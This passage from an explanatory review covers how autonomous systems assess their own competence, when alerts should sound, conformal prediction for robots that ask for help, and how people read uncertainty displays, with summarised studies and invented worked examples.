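| Past experience | How did this task and similar ones go before? | A first trip, or poor results on the same roads |

Israelsen and colleagues don't claim the list is complete, and they haven't settled how to combine the factors into one figure. They suggest showing all five, or only the lowest. The 2024 paper develops detailed methods for outcome assessment and solver quality.

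### Outcome assessment, step by step

The software first simulates the trip many times, using its policy and its model of the world, and adds up the points from each run. The user sets a standard, z∗, which is the lowest acceptable total. The software then calculates two averages over all the runs. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average amount by which runs exceed the standard, counting every run below it as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average amount by which runs fall short, counting every run above it as zero. With f̃(z) as the estimated probability density of a total z, the formulas are

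UPM = ∫ (z − z∗) f̃(z) dz, from z∗ to +∞

LPM = ∫ (z∗ − z) f̃(z) dz, from −∞ to z∗

I_O = 2 / (1 + e^(−k log(UPM/LPM))) − 1 = (UPMᵏ − LPMᵏ) / (UPMᵏ + LPMᵏ).

The outcome assessment, I_O, is a score that ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run exceeds it. The constant k sets how steeply the score changes around zero. When k is 1, the score is the average surplus minus the average shortfall, divided by their sum.

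Suppose the truck's software simulates 100 trips. The points come from the paper, but the results here are invented. In 60 trips the truck arrives after three steps and scores 700. In 30 it arrives after eight steps and scores 200. In the other 10 the gang catches it after two steps, for a score of −1,200. The table shows the report under three standards, with the labels from Conlon and colleagues' 2022 experiment.

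| Lowest acceptable total | Latest acceptable arrival | UPM | LPM | I_O | Label | Trips that meet the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 15 steps | 930 | 70 | 0.86 | very good | 90 |
| 0 | 10 steps | 480 | 120 | 0.60 | good | 90 |
| 600 | 4 steps | 60 | 300 | −0.67 | bad | 60 |

The truck, its policy and the 100 trips are the same in every row, so the report changes from "very good" to "bad" only because the dispatcher's standard changes.

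Israelsen and colleagues stress that the score is not a probability of success. Under the strictest standard, 60 trips in 100 are good enough, but the label is "bad" because the shortfalls are much larger than the surpluses. A dispatcher would be wrong to read "bad" as "will probably fail". For tasks in which only success or failure matters, Israelsen and colleagues describe a variant that compares the share of runs above the standard with the share below it. It would give 0.80 under the two looser standards and 0.20 under the strictest.

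The formula can also give the same score to very different risks. Suppose a truck has a 99% chance of beating the standard by 4 points and a 1% chance of missing it by 99. Its UPM is 3.96, its LPM is 0.99, and its score is 0.60. Another truck has a 1% chance of beating the standard by 396 points and a 99% chance of missing it by 1, and it also scores 0.60. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose other versions of the ratio to reduce it.

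The simulations kept the standard at zero and varied the roads, with 1,000 runs on each of three networks. The score was −1 on the network where the truck could not reach its destination without being captured, still low on the one where it had few routes, and much higher on the one where it had several ways to escape. A low score can therefore mean that the task is hard, even for the best possible policy.

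### Solver quality

A low score can also come from a poor policy. Solver quality compares the truck's solver with a "trusted" one that uses far more computing. Running the trusted solver before every trip would be impractical, so Israelsen and colleagues ran it in advance on 341 randomly generated road problems and trained neural networks to predict its results on new ones. Solver quality ranges from 0 to 2, and 1 means the truck's solver does about as well as the trusted one.

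They also compared solvers without the predictions. On a network of 13 intersections, solvers that looked at least six steps ahead matched a trusted solver that looked nine ahead. On a network of 45 intersections, where the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead, only solvers that looked 22 or more ahead matched it. A solver that looked one step ahead scored 0.83 there, and those that looked 4 to 19 ahead did worse. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that these solvers detected enough danger to make the truck hesitate, which lost it points, but not enough to plan a way round.

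The dispatcher needs both scores. In one test, Israelsen and colleagues stopped the solver early on a road network where a finished policy did well. Every simulated trip then ended below zero, so the outcome assessment was −1. That forecast was correct, but a dispatcher who saw only that score could have blamed the roads instead of the unfinished policy.

### The factors that are harder to compute

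Outcome assessment and solver quality are both calculated on the assumption that the machine's description of the task is correct. The other factors measure the quality of the description itself, which depends on what designers chose to include and what users wanted.

*Model and data validity* is the easiest of these to define. An engineer can use statistical tests to check how probable the truck's recorded trips would be if its model were correct. But the tests need records, and there are none on a first trip through a new town. Suitable tests are still an open problem when the model is a simulator or a neural network with no explicit table of probabilities.

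*Alignment with the user's intent* depends on whether the machine ranks outcomes as the user would and whether its description of the task includes everything that matters to the user. Engineers might check the first by comparing the machine's preferences with the user's choices. If the dispatcher cares about noise at night but the model has no variable for noise, calculations within the model cannot reveal the omission. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for checking whether a description includes everything that matters to the user. Any such measure would also have to give the same score to every description that represents the task equally well, and there are infinitely many of them.

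*Past experience* is hard to use because it may involve factors the model leaves out. For example, high fuel prices might lead the gang to give up chases early, or to wait in ambush on a stretch of road that is hard to escape. The truck's designers may not have foreseen this, but another delivery company's trucks may already have encountered it. The software would need a way to decide which of those trips resemble its own.

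### What people did with the reports

In an online experiment that Israelsen and Ahmed summarise, 255 paid participants acted as dispatchers and made 40 decisions each. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck, and a little if they cancelled. Those who saw the truck's self-confidence reports scored clearly better than those who saw none, and took about as long to decide. Their trust rose only slightly. Israelsen and colleagues took this to mean that the reports gave people realistic expectations of a truck that often failed.

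In a study by Conlon and colleagues, 155 online participants each guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal, and could switch at any time between driving it and letting it drive itself. The map showed only what lay near the robot and where it had already been. Craters ended the task, and debris pushed the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants lost points for failing, fewer for abandoning the task, and a tenth of a point for every move they made by hand.

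Before each task with a report, the robot simulated the drive 100 times, calculated its outcome assessment, and displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Some participants instead received randomly chosen reports. The robot drove well for some participants and made a random move half the time for others. Everyone also did some tasks without reports.

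Participants failed significantly less often with calculated reports than with none. They also abandoned more missions when a report was present, so some of the avoided failures were probably missions that people gave up. Whether that counts as a gain depends on the penalty for abandoning a mission, which in this game was 3 points, compared with 5 for a failure.

Participants also took over more of the driving when the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence, and left more of it to the robot when it reported "good" or "very good". But they tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, even when they were random. Participants couldn't see how a report was made, and the tasks were short, so they had little chance to discover that some reports were worthless.

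The calculated reports did not significantly raise participants' trust, whereas a robot that drove well raised it substantially. Later the same year, in *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) found that such reports improved performance and choices of when to rely on the robot in a similar online navigation task, and this time also increased trust. The evidence for better decisions is therefore more consistent than the evidence for higher trust. All of it comes from simple simulated tasks with participants recruited online, not people who supervise robots for a living.

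### When the model of the world is wrong

The truck simulates its trips with its own model, so any mistake in the model also affects the self-assessment. Suppose the gang chases the truck in the model but now waits in ambush on the real roads. In the invented example, the truck still arrives in 90 of 100 simulated trips and reports a score of 0.60, or "good". On the real roads, it would arrive after three steps in 40 trips and after eight steps in 20, and the gang would catch it in the other 40. The correct score would be −0.20, or "fair" on the same scale. Simulating 10,000 trips instead of 100 would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

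Solver quality would not reveal the mistake, because the trusted solver plans against the same model of the gang. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the data behind a self-assessment come largely from the machine's own model of the task, and that a machine can at best detect what its designers built it to look for.

The grid experiment may contain an accidental example. Conlon and colleagues say they calculated the reports by simulating the good driving policy, and they don't mention a separate calculation for the robot that made random moves. If there was none, that robot's reports were calculated for a better driver than the one the participants had. Participants tended to follow the reports regardless of accuracy, so such a mistake would probably have affected what they did.

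### Updating the estimate during the task

While it works, a machine can look for signs that its model is wrong. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, built a robot that compares its predicted position with its measured position every second. The robot calculates a surprise index, which is the total probability of all readings less likely than the one observed. A value near 1 means the reading is close to the prediction. If the model predicts that the robot will be 3 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the robot is only 1 metre along, the index is about 0.05. When the index falls below a threshold the designer has set, the robot simulates the rest of the task again and sends its operator a new report.

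The simulation test of the index had 20 runs in each of three conditions. The index averaged 0.88 when the robot's model included a stretch of ground that slowed the robot and disturbed its movement, 0.16 when the model omitted that ground, and 0.08 when the model omitted a wall across the path. So the index detected a wrong model, which neither outcome assessment nor solver quality can do.

Checking the index took about 0.003 seconds, but each new round of simulations took 46 seconds on average, and the robot was supposed to finish the whole drive in 60. The researchers did not count calculation time as driving time. A higher threshold triggered more reassessments, which made the reports more accurate but required more computing. A search robot that can stop may be able to wait 46 seconds, but a pilot on final approach could not.

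Updating also has limits that faster computers would not remove:

- The index covers only the quantities that the designer lists, which here were the robot's three position coordinates. A fault in anything else would show only if it moved the robot away from its predicted position.
- Like other checks on prediction errors, it reacts late. The doughnut truck's position would match its predictions until it drove into the ambush.
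- A new simulation helps only if the model has improved. In the test of updated reports, the robot could sense the rough ground and the wall, and it added each one to its model. Its confidence was high at the start, fell when it reached the rough ground, and was close to zero once it had found the wall. Without those sensors, the robot would have run the same faulty model again from a new position.

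(Both this paper and the 2022 grid study print the scoring formula without the logarithm. Taken literally, neither version could ever produce a score below the middle of the scale. The robots in both did report low confidence, so the formulas are probably misprints.)

The part of the 2024 work that involved people was a small demonstration, not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how well operators use reports that change while they work. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* extends outcome assessment to an uncrewed aircraft on a surveillance mission and reports that the scores reflected changes in the aircraft's ability.

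### Checks from outside the model

Another approach, used in *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* (2023), is to check the designers' assumptions one by one while the robot runs. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex system rests on a huge number of assumptions, and that designers cannot know beforehand which ones will matter. A broken assumption may also lower the chance of success without ruling it out. A novelty score is another source of doubt that doesn't depend on simulated trips.

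Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, trained a second model to judge the robot's first self-assessment. On a simulated navigation task and a task with a real type of robot arm, the second model separated successes from failures very well, even when the first self-assessment separated them poorly. A model like this can correct recurring overconfidence, provided its training examples include the conditions in which the overconfidence appears.

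The most direct check is to compare what a machine predicted with what happened. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. If the truck always gives itself a 90% chance and succeeds in 90 of 100 trips, its Brier score is 0.09. If the gang's ambushes cut its successes to 60 and it still gives itself 90%, the score rises to 0.33. The score measures the quality of the forecasts, not the driving, so a truck that always gives itself a 0% chance and always fails gets a 0, the best possible score.

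Checking a machine's estimate of its own chance of success requires real results from the conditions in question. If an autopilot has no recorded landings in a 23-knot crosswind, its makers can test its estimate for those conditions only against simulations, which may contain the same errors as the autopilot.

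## When the machine should alert its operator

A novelty score or an estimate of success can take many values, but a simple alert is either on or off, so designers choose a threshold at which the machine alerts its operator. A low threshold would make the autopilot warn the pilot about most landings, while a high one could keep it silent at 23 knots. The right threshold depends on how well the score separates ordinary situations from unfamiliar ones, how often unfamiliar ones occur, and how much harm false alarms and missed warnings do. It also depends on how pilots respond to the alerts once they have experience with them.

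### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

Signal detection theory describes how people and machines decide whether something is present when the evidence is noisy. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people work with imperfect alarms, uses the theory to sort an alarm's results into four kinds.

| | Unfamiliar situation | Ordinary situation |
|---|---|---|
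| Alert | hit | false alarm |
| Silence | miss | correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of unfamiliar situations that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary situations that do. Both depend on the alert threshold and on the detector's sensitivity, which is how far apart its scores for ordinary and unfamiliar situations are.

Suppose the scores of ordinary situations form a bell curve, and the scores of unfamiliar ones form another of the same width, centred about 4 standard deviations higher. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the ordinary average gives a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the opposite. Reducing both requires a more sensitive detector.

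### Why most alerts about rare situations are false

When unfamiliar situations are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar situations and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary checks, and 1 check in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In 100,000 checks, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 ordinary ones. The operator hears 1,094 alerts, of which about 9% are real.

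Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. If p is the share of checks that are unfamiliar (the base rate), H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are real = Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p)) = 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.09.

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. It changes enormously with the base rate, even though the detector stays the same.

| Unfamiliar checks | Hits in 100,000 checks | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
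|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

Experts also find this calculation hard. Schuler describes a 1998 study in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems of this kind. The physicians got the right answer in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients.

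The same detector is rarely wrong when it stays silent. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it is silent on 98,906 of 100,000 checks, and only 5 of those, or about 1 in 20,000, are unfamiliar situations. A pilot would be right to relax when it is silent and to doubt it when it sounds.

Laboratory results on alarms should be interpreted with care because, as Schuler notes, real hazards are usually rare and experimenters make them more common. An alarm that is usually right when it sounds in an experiment where half of the trials contain a problem could be wrong almost every time it sounds in service.

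### The formula for the best threshold

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, name three things that determine the best threshold: the probability of a problem, the costs of errors and the payoffs of correct responses. Signal detection theory combines them in one formula. The machine should alert when the score is at least β times as probable in an unfamiliar situation as in an ordinary one, where

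β = (1 − p)/p × (V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M).

Here C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss, and V_CR and V_H are the values of a correct rejection and a hit. The formula comes from comparing two expected losses. If a situation with a given score has a probability P of being unfamiliar, the expected loss from staying silent is P times the harm of a miss, and the expected loss from alerting is (1 − P) times the harm of a false alarm. The machine should alert when the expected loss from staying silent is larger.

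To keep the numbers simple, this example assigns no value to correct responses. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, β is 999, so the machine should alert only on very strong evidence. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β falls to about 10. The next table applies this to the bell curves above, again for 100,000 checks, 100 of which involve unfamiliar situations.

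| Threshold (standard deviations above the ordinary average) | Hits | False alarms | Alerts that are real | Best if a miss costs this many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 98 | 2,273 | 4% | about 940 |
| 2.33 | 95 | 999 | 9% | about 260 |
| 3.0 | 83 | 135 | 38% | about 18 |
| 3.5 | 68 | 23 | 75% | about 2.4 |

The detector whose alerts are 91% false is the right choice if a miss does about 260 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio is easy to justify when a miss can destroy an aircraft.

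The harm from a wrong alerting decision is hard to measure, though, and it changes during a flight. A false alarm at cruising altitude makes the pilot check the instruments, while one on final approach may make the pilot abandon the landing, so one fixed threshold cannot be best for both. The formula also treats each alert separately, as if the pilot would respond to the thousandth just as to the first. If false alarms make the pilot slower to respond to later alerts, the formula should include that delay in the harm from a false alarm, and designers need experiments to estimate it.

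### What false alarms and misses do to people

Researchers on alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is getting on with other work while the system is silent. Reliance has a broader meaning in the rest of the field. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make alerts less believable, and misses should reduce only reliance.

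Dixon and colleagues tested this with 32 students in an experiment published in 2007. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that left its safe range on half of the trials. Reading the gauge took mental arithmetic. One group worked without help, and a second heard a spoken alert that was always right. The other two groups heard an alert that was right on 60% of 80 trials. The false-alarm group heard it on all 40 trials when the gauge left its safe range, but also on 32 of the 40 when it didn't. The miss group heard it on only 8 of the 40 trials when the gauge left its safe range, and never when it didn't. Everyone knew in advance whether the alert was reliable and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

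After a correct alert, the miss group responded in 0.37 seconds on average and the group with the perfect alert in 0.41. The false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds, longer than the roughly 0.9 seconds that the unaided students needed to spot a failure. The false-alarm group still agreed with 93% of the correct alerts, so Dixon and colleagues infer that these students checked the gauge before they answered. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alerts.

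Students in the miss group watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures that the alert missed, but their tracking got worse, as the theory predicts.

The false-alarm group's tracking did not fit the theory. Their alert never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge whenever the alert was silent. Yet before any alert sounded, they tracked worse than both the group with the perfect alert and the students with no alert. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may lower people's trust in the whole system. They also cite an eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, in which frequent false alarms drew participants' gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

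Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses, based on a comparison of eight students with seven, after dropping one outlier. Their false-alarm group heard an alert on 80% of quiet trials, a rate few designers would accept. The difference in tracking between the false-alarm and miss groups was not statistically significant.

Other experiments point the opposite way. Schuler describes one from 2007 in which Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots track a target while using an imperfect alert to watch for air traffic conflicts. The students performed better when a lower alert threshold produced four false alarms for every miss than when false alarms and misses were equally common. In 2010, Gérard and Manzey found that small changes in how often silence was correct strongly affected people's behaviour, while similar changes in how often alerts were correct did not.

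Operators seem much less likely to ignore alerts that they can check. In four experiments from 2014 that Schuler summarises, Manzey and colleagues had people run a simulated chemical plant in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were real. When participants could not check the alarms and half or fewer were real, many ignored nearly all of them. When participants could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. This benefit shrank when participants had more other work to do, and they began to ignore alarms again.

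When only 9% of alarms are real, the pilot therefore needs a quick way to check them. Suppose a pilot has no such check and ignores half the alerts from the detector with a threshold of 2.33. That pilot acts on about 48 of the 100 unfamiliar situations. With a threshold of 3.0, the detector catches only 83 of them, but a pilot who answers 90% of its alerts acts on about 75. These response rates are invented, but they show how a detector that catches fewer unfamiliar situations can protect the aircraft better.

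People who distrust one alarm can also come to distrust others. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) warns that frequent false conflict alerts could lead air traffic controllers to disregard other alerts with the same sound. In hospitals, this problem is called alarm fatigue. Most of the definitions that *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* collected from 32 publications include growing insensitivity to alarms that are frequent or require no action.

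Rare misses bring a different risk, because operators learn not to look when a system's silence is almost always right. Schuler combined the results of experiments in which people did two tasks at once and found that they checked both alerts and silence less often as each became more reliable. The drop was somewhat steeper for silence, though the difference was only marginally significant. Checking less is sensible for someone with other work to do, but it means that an operator whose system misses a problem once in every 20,000 times it stays silent is unlikely to be looking when that happens.

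### Is 70% reliability enough?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an alerting aid must be before it helps its operator. They scored 35 comparisons from earlier experiments by whether people did significantly better or worse with an imperfect aid than without one. A line through the scores crossed from harm to benefit at about 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Reliability here means the share of all the aid's responses, both alerts and silences, that are correct.

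The US Federal Aviation Administration later needed such a figure for software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including studies, and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a crossover at 65%, close to the earlier figure, but the 95% interval ran from 39% to 72%.

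The crossover also depends on very little evidence of harm, since only 2 of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the student experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Rein and colleagues point out that the data contain no crossover without these two studies. They found no reliable link between an aid's benefit and either its hit rate or the share of its alerts that are real. The link with false alarms was negative at first, but it became positive when they removed four influential data points.

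A more basic problem is that overall reliability means little when unfamiliar situations are rare. The detector whose alerts are 91% false is correct on 98,996 of 100,000 checks, so its reliability is 99%. A detector that never sounded would score 99.9%. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the conflict software. Its reliability was above the 65% crossover when they counted every pair of aircraft that it correctly did not flag, but below 39%, the bottom of their interval, when they counted none of those pairs. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs to count.

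The 70% figure is therefore a rough summary of laboratory experiments in which problems were common. For an alert about unfamiliar situations, it is more useful to know what share of alerts are real, what share of problems the system misses, and how long an operator needs to check.

### Alerts with more than one level

A single threshold loses information because a score just above it and a score far above it produce the same sound. A graded alert, or likelihood alarm, keeps some of that information by signaling several levels of likelihood. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had participants follow a target with a joystick while deciding whether a display of four numbers contained a signal. An automated monitor gave them alerts with either two states or four levels of likelihood, in speech or on a screen. The graded alerts helped people divide their attention between the tasks and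 did not necessarily increase the load on their attention. According to Schuler, only six students took part, in about 8,000 trials, and the graded alerts worked better than the two-state ones only when the tracking was hard.

The bell-curve example shows the advantage. Suppose a score between 2.33 and 3.5 standard deviations lights an amber lamp, and a higher score sounds a red warning.

| Level | Alerts in 100,000 checks | Real | Share that are real |
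|---|---|---|---|
| Amber lamp | 1,003 | 27 | 3% |
| Red warning | 91 | 68 | 75% |

A single threshold at 2.33 would give the pilot 1,094 identical alerts, whereas two alert levels let the pilot act at once on 91 of them and leave the rest for a spare moment. This helps busy pilots most, which fits the 1988 result.

Two alert levels offer no gain over a single alert if the pilot responds to both in the same way or has no time to spare. They do worse than a single alert if the pilot learns that the amber lamp is nearly always wrong and stops looking at it. The system then misses 32 in 100 unfamiliar situations, compared with 5 for a single alert that the pilot heeds. Two or three levels make sense when each has its own response, such as glancing at the wind reading for amber and preparing to fly by hand for red. A fourth or fifth level would also need its own response.

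Later tests show modest gains. Schuler describes a 2017 experiment by Fletcher and colleagues in which people looked for enemy submarines on a simulated radar display. A graded visual alarm changed how readily they reported a submarine and where they looked, but it did not make them better at telling submarines from other objects.

Another option is to keep a simple alert and tell operators how often it is right. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2009 with an aid that identified soldiers as friendly or unknown. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when they knew what share of its "unknown" reports were right. Bagheri and Jamieson had found in 2004 that telling people an aid's hit rate didn't help. The difference makes sense, because an operator who hears an alert needs to know how likely it is to be real, and the hit rate doesn't measure that.

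Operators may learn much the same thing from experience, only more slowly. In Schuler's experiments, people who received likelihood information adjusted slightly faster than people who did not. In a 2016 warehouse simulation by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, participants heard accurate or inaccurate statements about an aid's reliability before they began, but the statements did not change how they used it over two or four days. An operator who meets an unfamiliar situation once a year gets no such practice, so good likelihood information may help more in those situations than these experiments suggest.

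### Setting a threshold from past cases

The best-threshold formula needs base rates and probability curves that designers rarely know. Conformal prediction avoids them by setting a threshold from past cases with known answers. The designer chooses a maximum error rate, say 15%, and the method finds a threshold that keeps the error rate at or below that limit.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person a question. KnowNo uses a language model, a program that predicts text, to choose the robot's next step. Given a scene and an instruction, the model writes four possible steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

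The threshold comes from calibration cases, scenes where people have marked the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the right option, so a high score means the model did badly.

1. Sort the 400 scores from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply 401 by 0.85, which is 340.85, and round up to 341.
3. Take the 341st smallest score as the cut-off.

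Suppose the 341st score is 0.92. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.92, or 8%. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it shows them to a person and asks. For example, a person might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If the model gives 52% to the plastic bowl, 37% to the metal one and less than 8% to each other option, the robot asks which bowl the person means. If only the plastic bowl were there and its option had 95%, the robot would go ahead.

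This works because the new scene's score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, provided the scene comes from the same mix of scenes as the 400. The chance that it ranks among the lowest 341 is therefore 341/401, just over 85%. In those cases, the right option is among those the robot keeps. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to hold.

This 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 cases the designer might have collected, and an unlucky set would give less. Ren and colleagues used a stricter cut-off, so that 99 sets in 100 would give at least 85%. By the binomial distribution, this moves the cut-off from the 341st score to about the 357th. The robot then keeps more options and asks more often.

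### Robots that ask for help

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with PaLM 2, a 2023 Google language model, on deliberately ambiguous instructions. A simulated robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague phrases such as "a few blocks". KnowNo stayed closest to the 85% target across three kinds of ambiguity, with 200 trials of each. Another method, which added the most probable options until their total passed a set figure, missed the target unpredictably. At some success levels, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than that method.

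The researchers also ran two kinds of test on real robots.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | in 92% of trials |
| | rival method | 76% | 72% | in 100% of trials |
| | never asks | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | about 75% | in 67% of trials |
| | rival method | 87% | about 75% | in 81% of trials |
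| | never asks | 62% | 51% | never |

Asking for help clearly improved results, and KnowNo needed to ask less often than its rival to reach the same share of correct plans. It still asked in most trials, and a fleet of driverless taxis that did the same would overwhelm its remote staff. The guarantee limits only how often the correct option is missing from the robot's list, so a weaker model can meet the target by asking people for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which is weaker at this task, the share of correct plans in the kitchen tasks stayed at 87%, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases.

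In the kitchen trials, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed the task in only about three quarters of trials, because the guarantee covers the choice of step and not the grasping and carrying. The guarantee also holds only if the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and the person always answers correctly. Ren and colleagues list all of these as limitations. A person who has already answered dozens of needless questions may get some answers wrong.

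### Why the guarantee fails in unfamiliar situations

The counting argument depends on the new scene coming from the same mix as the calibration cases, and an unfamiliar situation by definition does not. Suppose all 400 calibration scenes come from an office kitchen, and the robot then works in a hospital, where it finds a kind of container that appeared in none of them. The model gives 97% to an option that treats the container as an ordinary cup, and 1% to the right one. Only one option passes the 8% limit, so the robot acts without asking. The runway classifier that classified snow as dry made the same kind of mistake.

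The guarantee is weak for rare situations, even those in the mix, because it concerns the average. If 1 scene in 20 is unusual, the robot could fail in all of those scenes and still reach 85% overall by succeeding in about 89% of the others. If 1 scene in 1,000 is unusual, a set of 400 calibration cases has about a two-in-three chance of containing none.

The same method can limit false alarms, and its assumption is easier to meet there. An engineer collects novelty scores from 400 ordinary situations and, for a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, sets the threshold at the 397th smallest score. As long as ordinary conditions don't change, a new ordinary situation will score above the threshold at most 1% of the time. With only ten successful runs, the number Römer and colleagues had for each of their real robot tasks, the lowest false-alarm rate an engineer can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about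 9%. Guaranteeing 5% takes at least 19 cases.

The robot can therefore combine the two uses. It first checks whether its surroundings resemble the calibration scenes, and asks for help if they don't. If they do, it uses the conformal threshold to decide whether the instruction is clear enough to act on. In unfamiliar situations, the robot then depends entirely on the novelty check, whose miss rate has no guarantee because nobody can collect calibration cases from situations nobody has foreseen.

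## Forms of uncertainty display and how people read them

Autopilot designers can signal an 80% chance of a safe automatic landing with a number, a phrase, a gauge, a blurred icon, an amber light or a buzz in the seat. These forms differ in how precisely they convey the estimate, how much they distract the pilot from the runway, and how people misread them.

### Numbers

A percentage keeps the most detail, but people have to look directly at it to read it, and it means little until they know what it measures. In the experiment behind *Uncertainty on Display*, 26 people in virtual reality crossed a dark street in front of a driverless car that always stopped. In half of the conditions, a screen on the front of the car showed the words "Pedestrian Detected" with either 90% or 20%, without any explanation of the figure. In interviews afterwards, seven participants described it as the car's confidence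 and six as its accuracy in detecting them, but four had taken it for the battery level.

Those participants were pedestrians, whereas an operator would have training. Even a trained operator may be unsure whether "80%" on an autopilot refers to the wind estimate, the landing or the system's general record. A fuller label such as "safe touchdown: 80%" makes this clear but takes longer to read.

People also disagree about what percentage is high enough to feel safe. One participant would have felt safe crossing at 90%, while another felt insecure even at 95%. An airline pilot would agree with the second, since a 5% chance of a bad landing is enormous in aviation.

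Numerical confidence displays can slow people down. Verame, Costanza and Ramchurn (2016), in *The Effect of Displaying System Confidence Information*, cite a study of software that filled in forms and showed its confidence in each entry. People took longer and made more errors with the display because they often stopped to double-check low-confidence entries. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* suggests that results for numerical displays are mixed partly because people have trouble with probabilities. In its experiment, 104 people answered customer emails with AI-ranked suggestions, and workload did not differ significantly between decimal numbers and a traffic light display.

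### Words

Readers disagree about what range of probabilities a phrase such as "probably safe" covers. One pilot may take it to mean 60% and another 85%. But a phrase can also give the reason for the doubt, such as "no recorded landings in this wind" or "wind readings disagree", whereas 80% alone could describe either situation.

*Displaying uncertainty* (2005) compared blurred icons, phrases and numbers in a decision task and found few differences between them. People did better when any of these displays had finer steps. In one experiment, participants rated how well each expression fitted each probability, and their ratings were similar to one another and matched the meanings the researchers intended. So phrases can work about as well as numbers when designers choose a small, ordered set and people have time to learn it.

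Language models use a wide range of hedges, which they produce by prediction like the rest of their text, so "I'm fairly sure" may not match any calculated probability. In a 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

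Later work studied the wording models use by default, without hedges added by researchers. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' default explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people got better at judging its accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Critical or Compliant?*, another 2025 study, found that a confident tone made people worse at spotting errors in a model's reasoning, while they kept relying on the model.

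An assistant that writes to a pilot or remote operator in sentences therefore gives an uncertainty signal through the tone and length of its messages, even if its designers didn't plan one. A hedge on every message would be as useless as a display that shows 80% on every approach. Participants in these experiments answered questions at their own pace, but an operator with seconds to act may not read as far as the hedge.

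### Symbols, gauges and blurred icons

A warning symbol takes very little attention to read because it is either lit or dark. It shows almost none of the detail in the uncertainty estimate, and operators can learn what it means only through training.

A gauge shows the estimate as a length or an angle, so a pilot who glances at it can see a sudden fall in confidence without reading anything. The scale needs marks, though, because a bar that is four-fifths full could be reassuring or alarming. *Uncertainty on Display* used a percentage instead of a bar partly for this reason.

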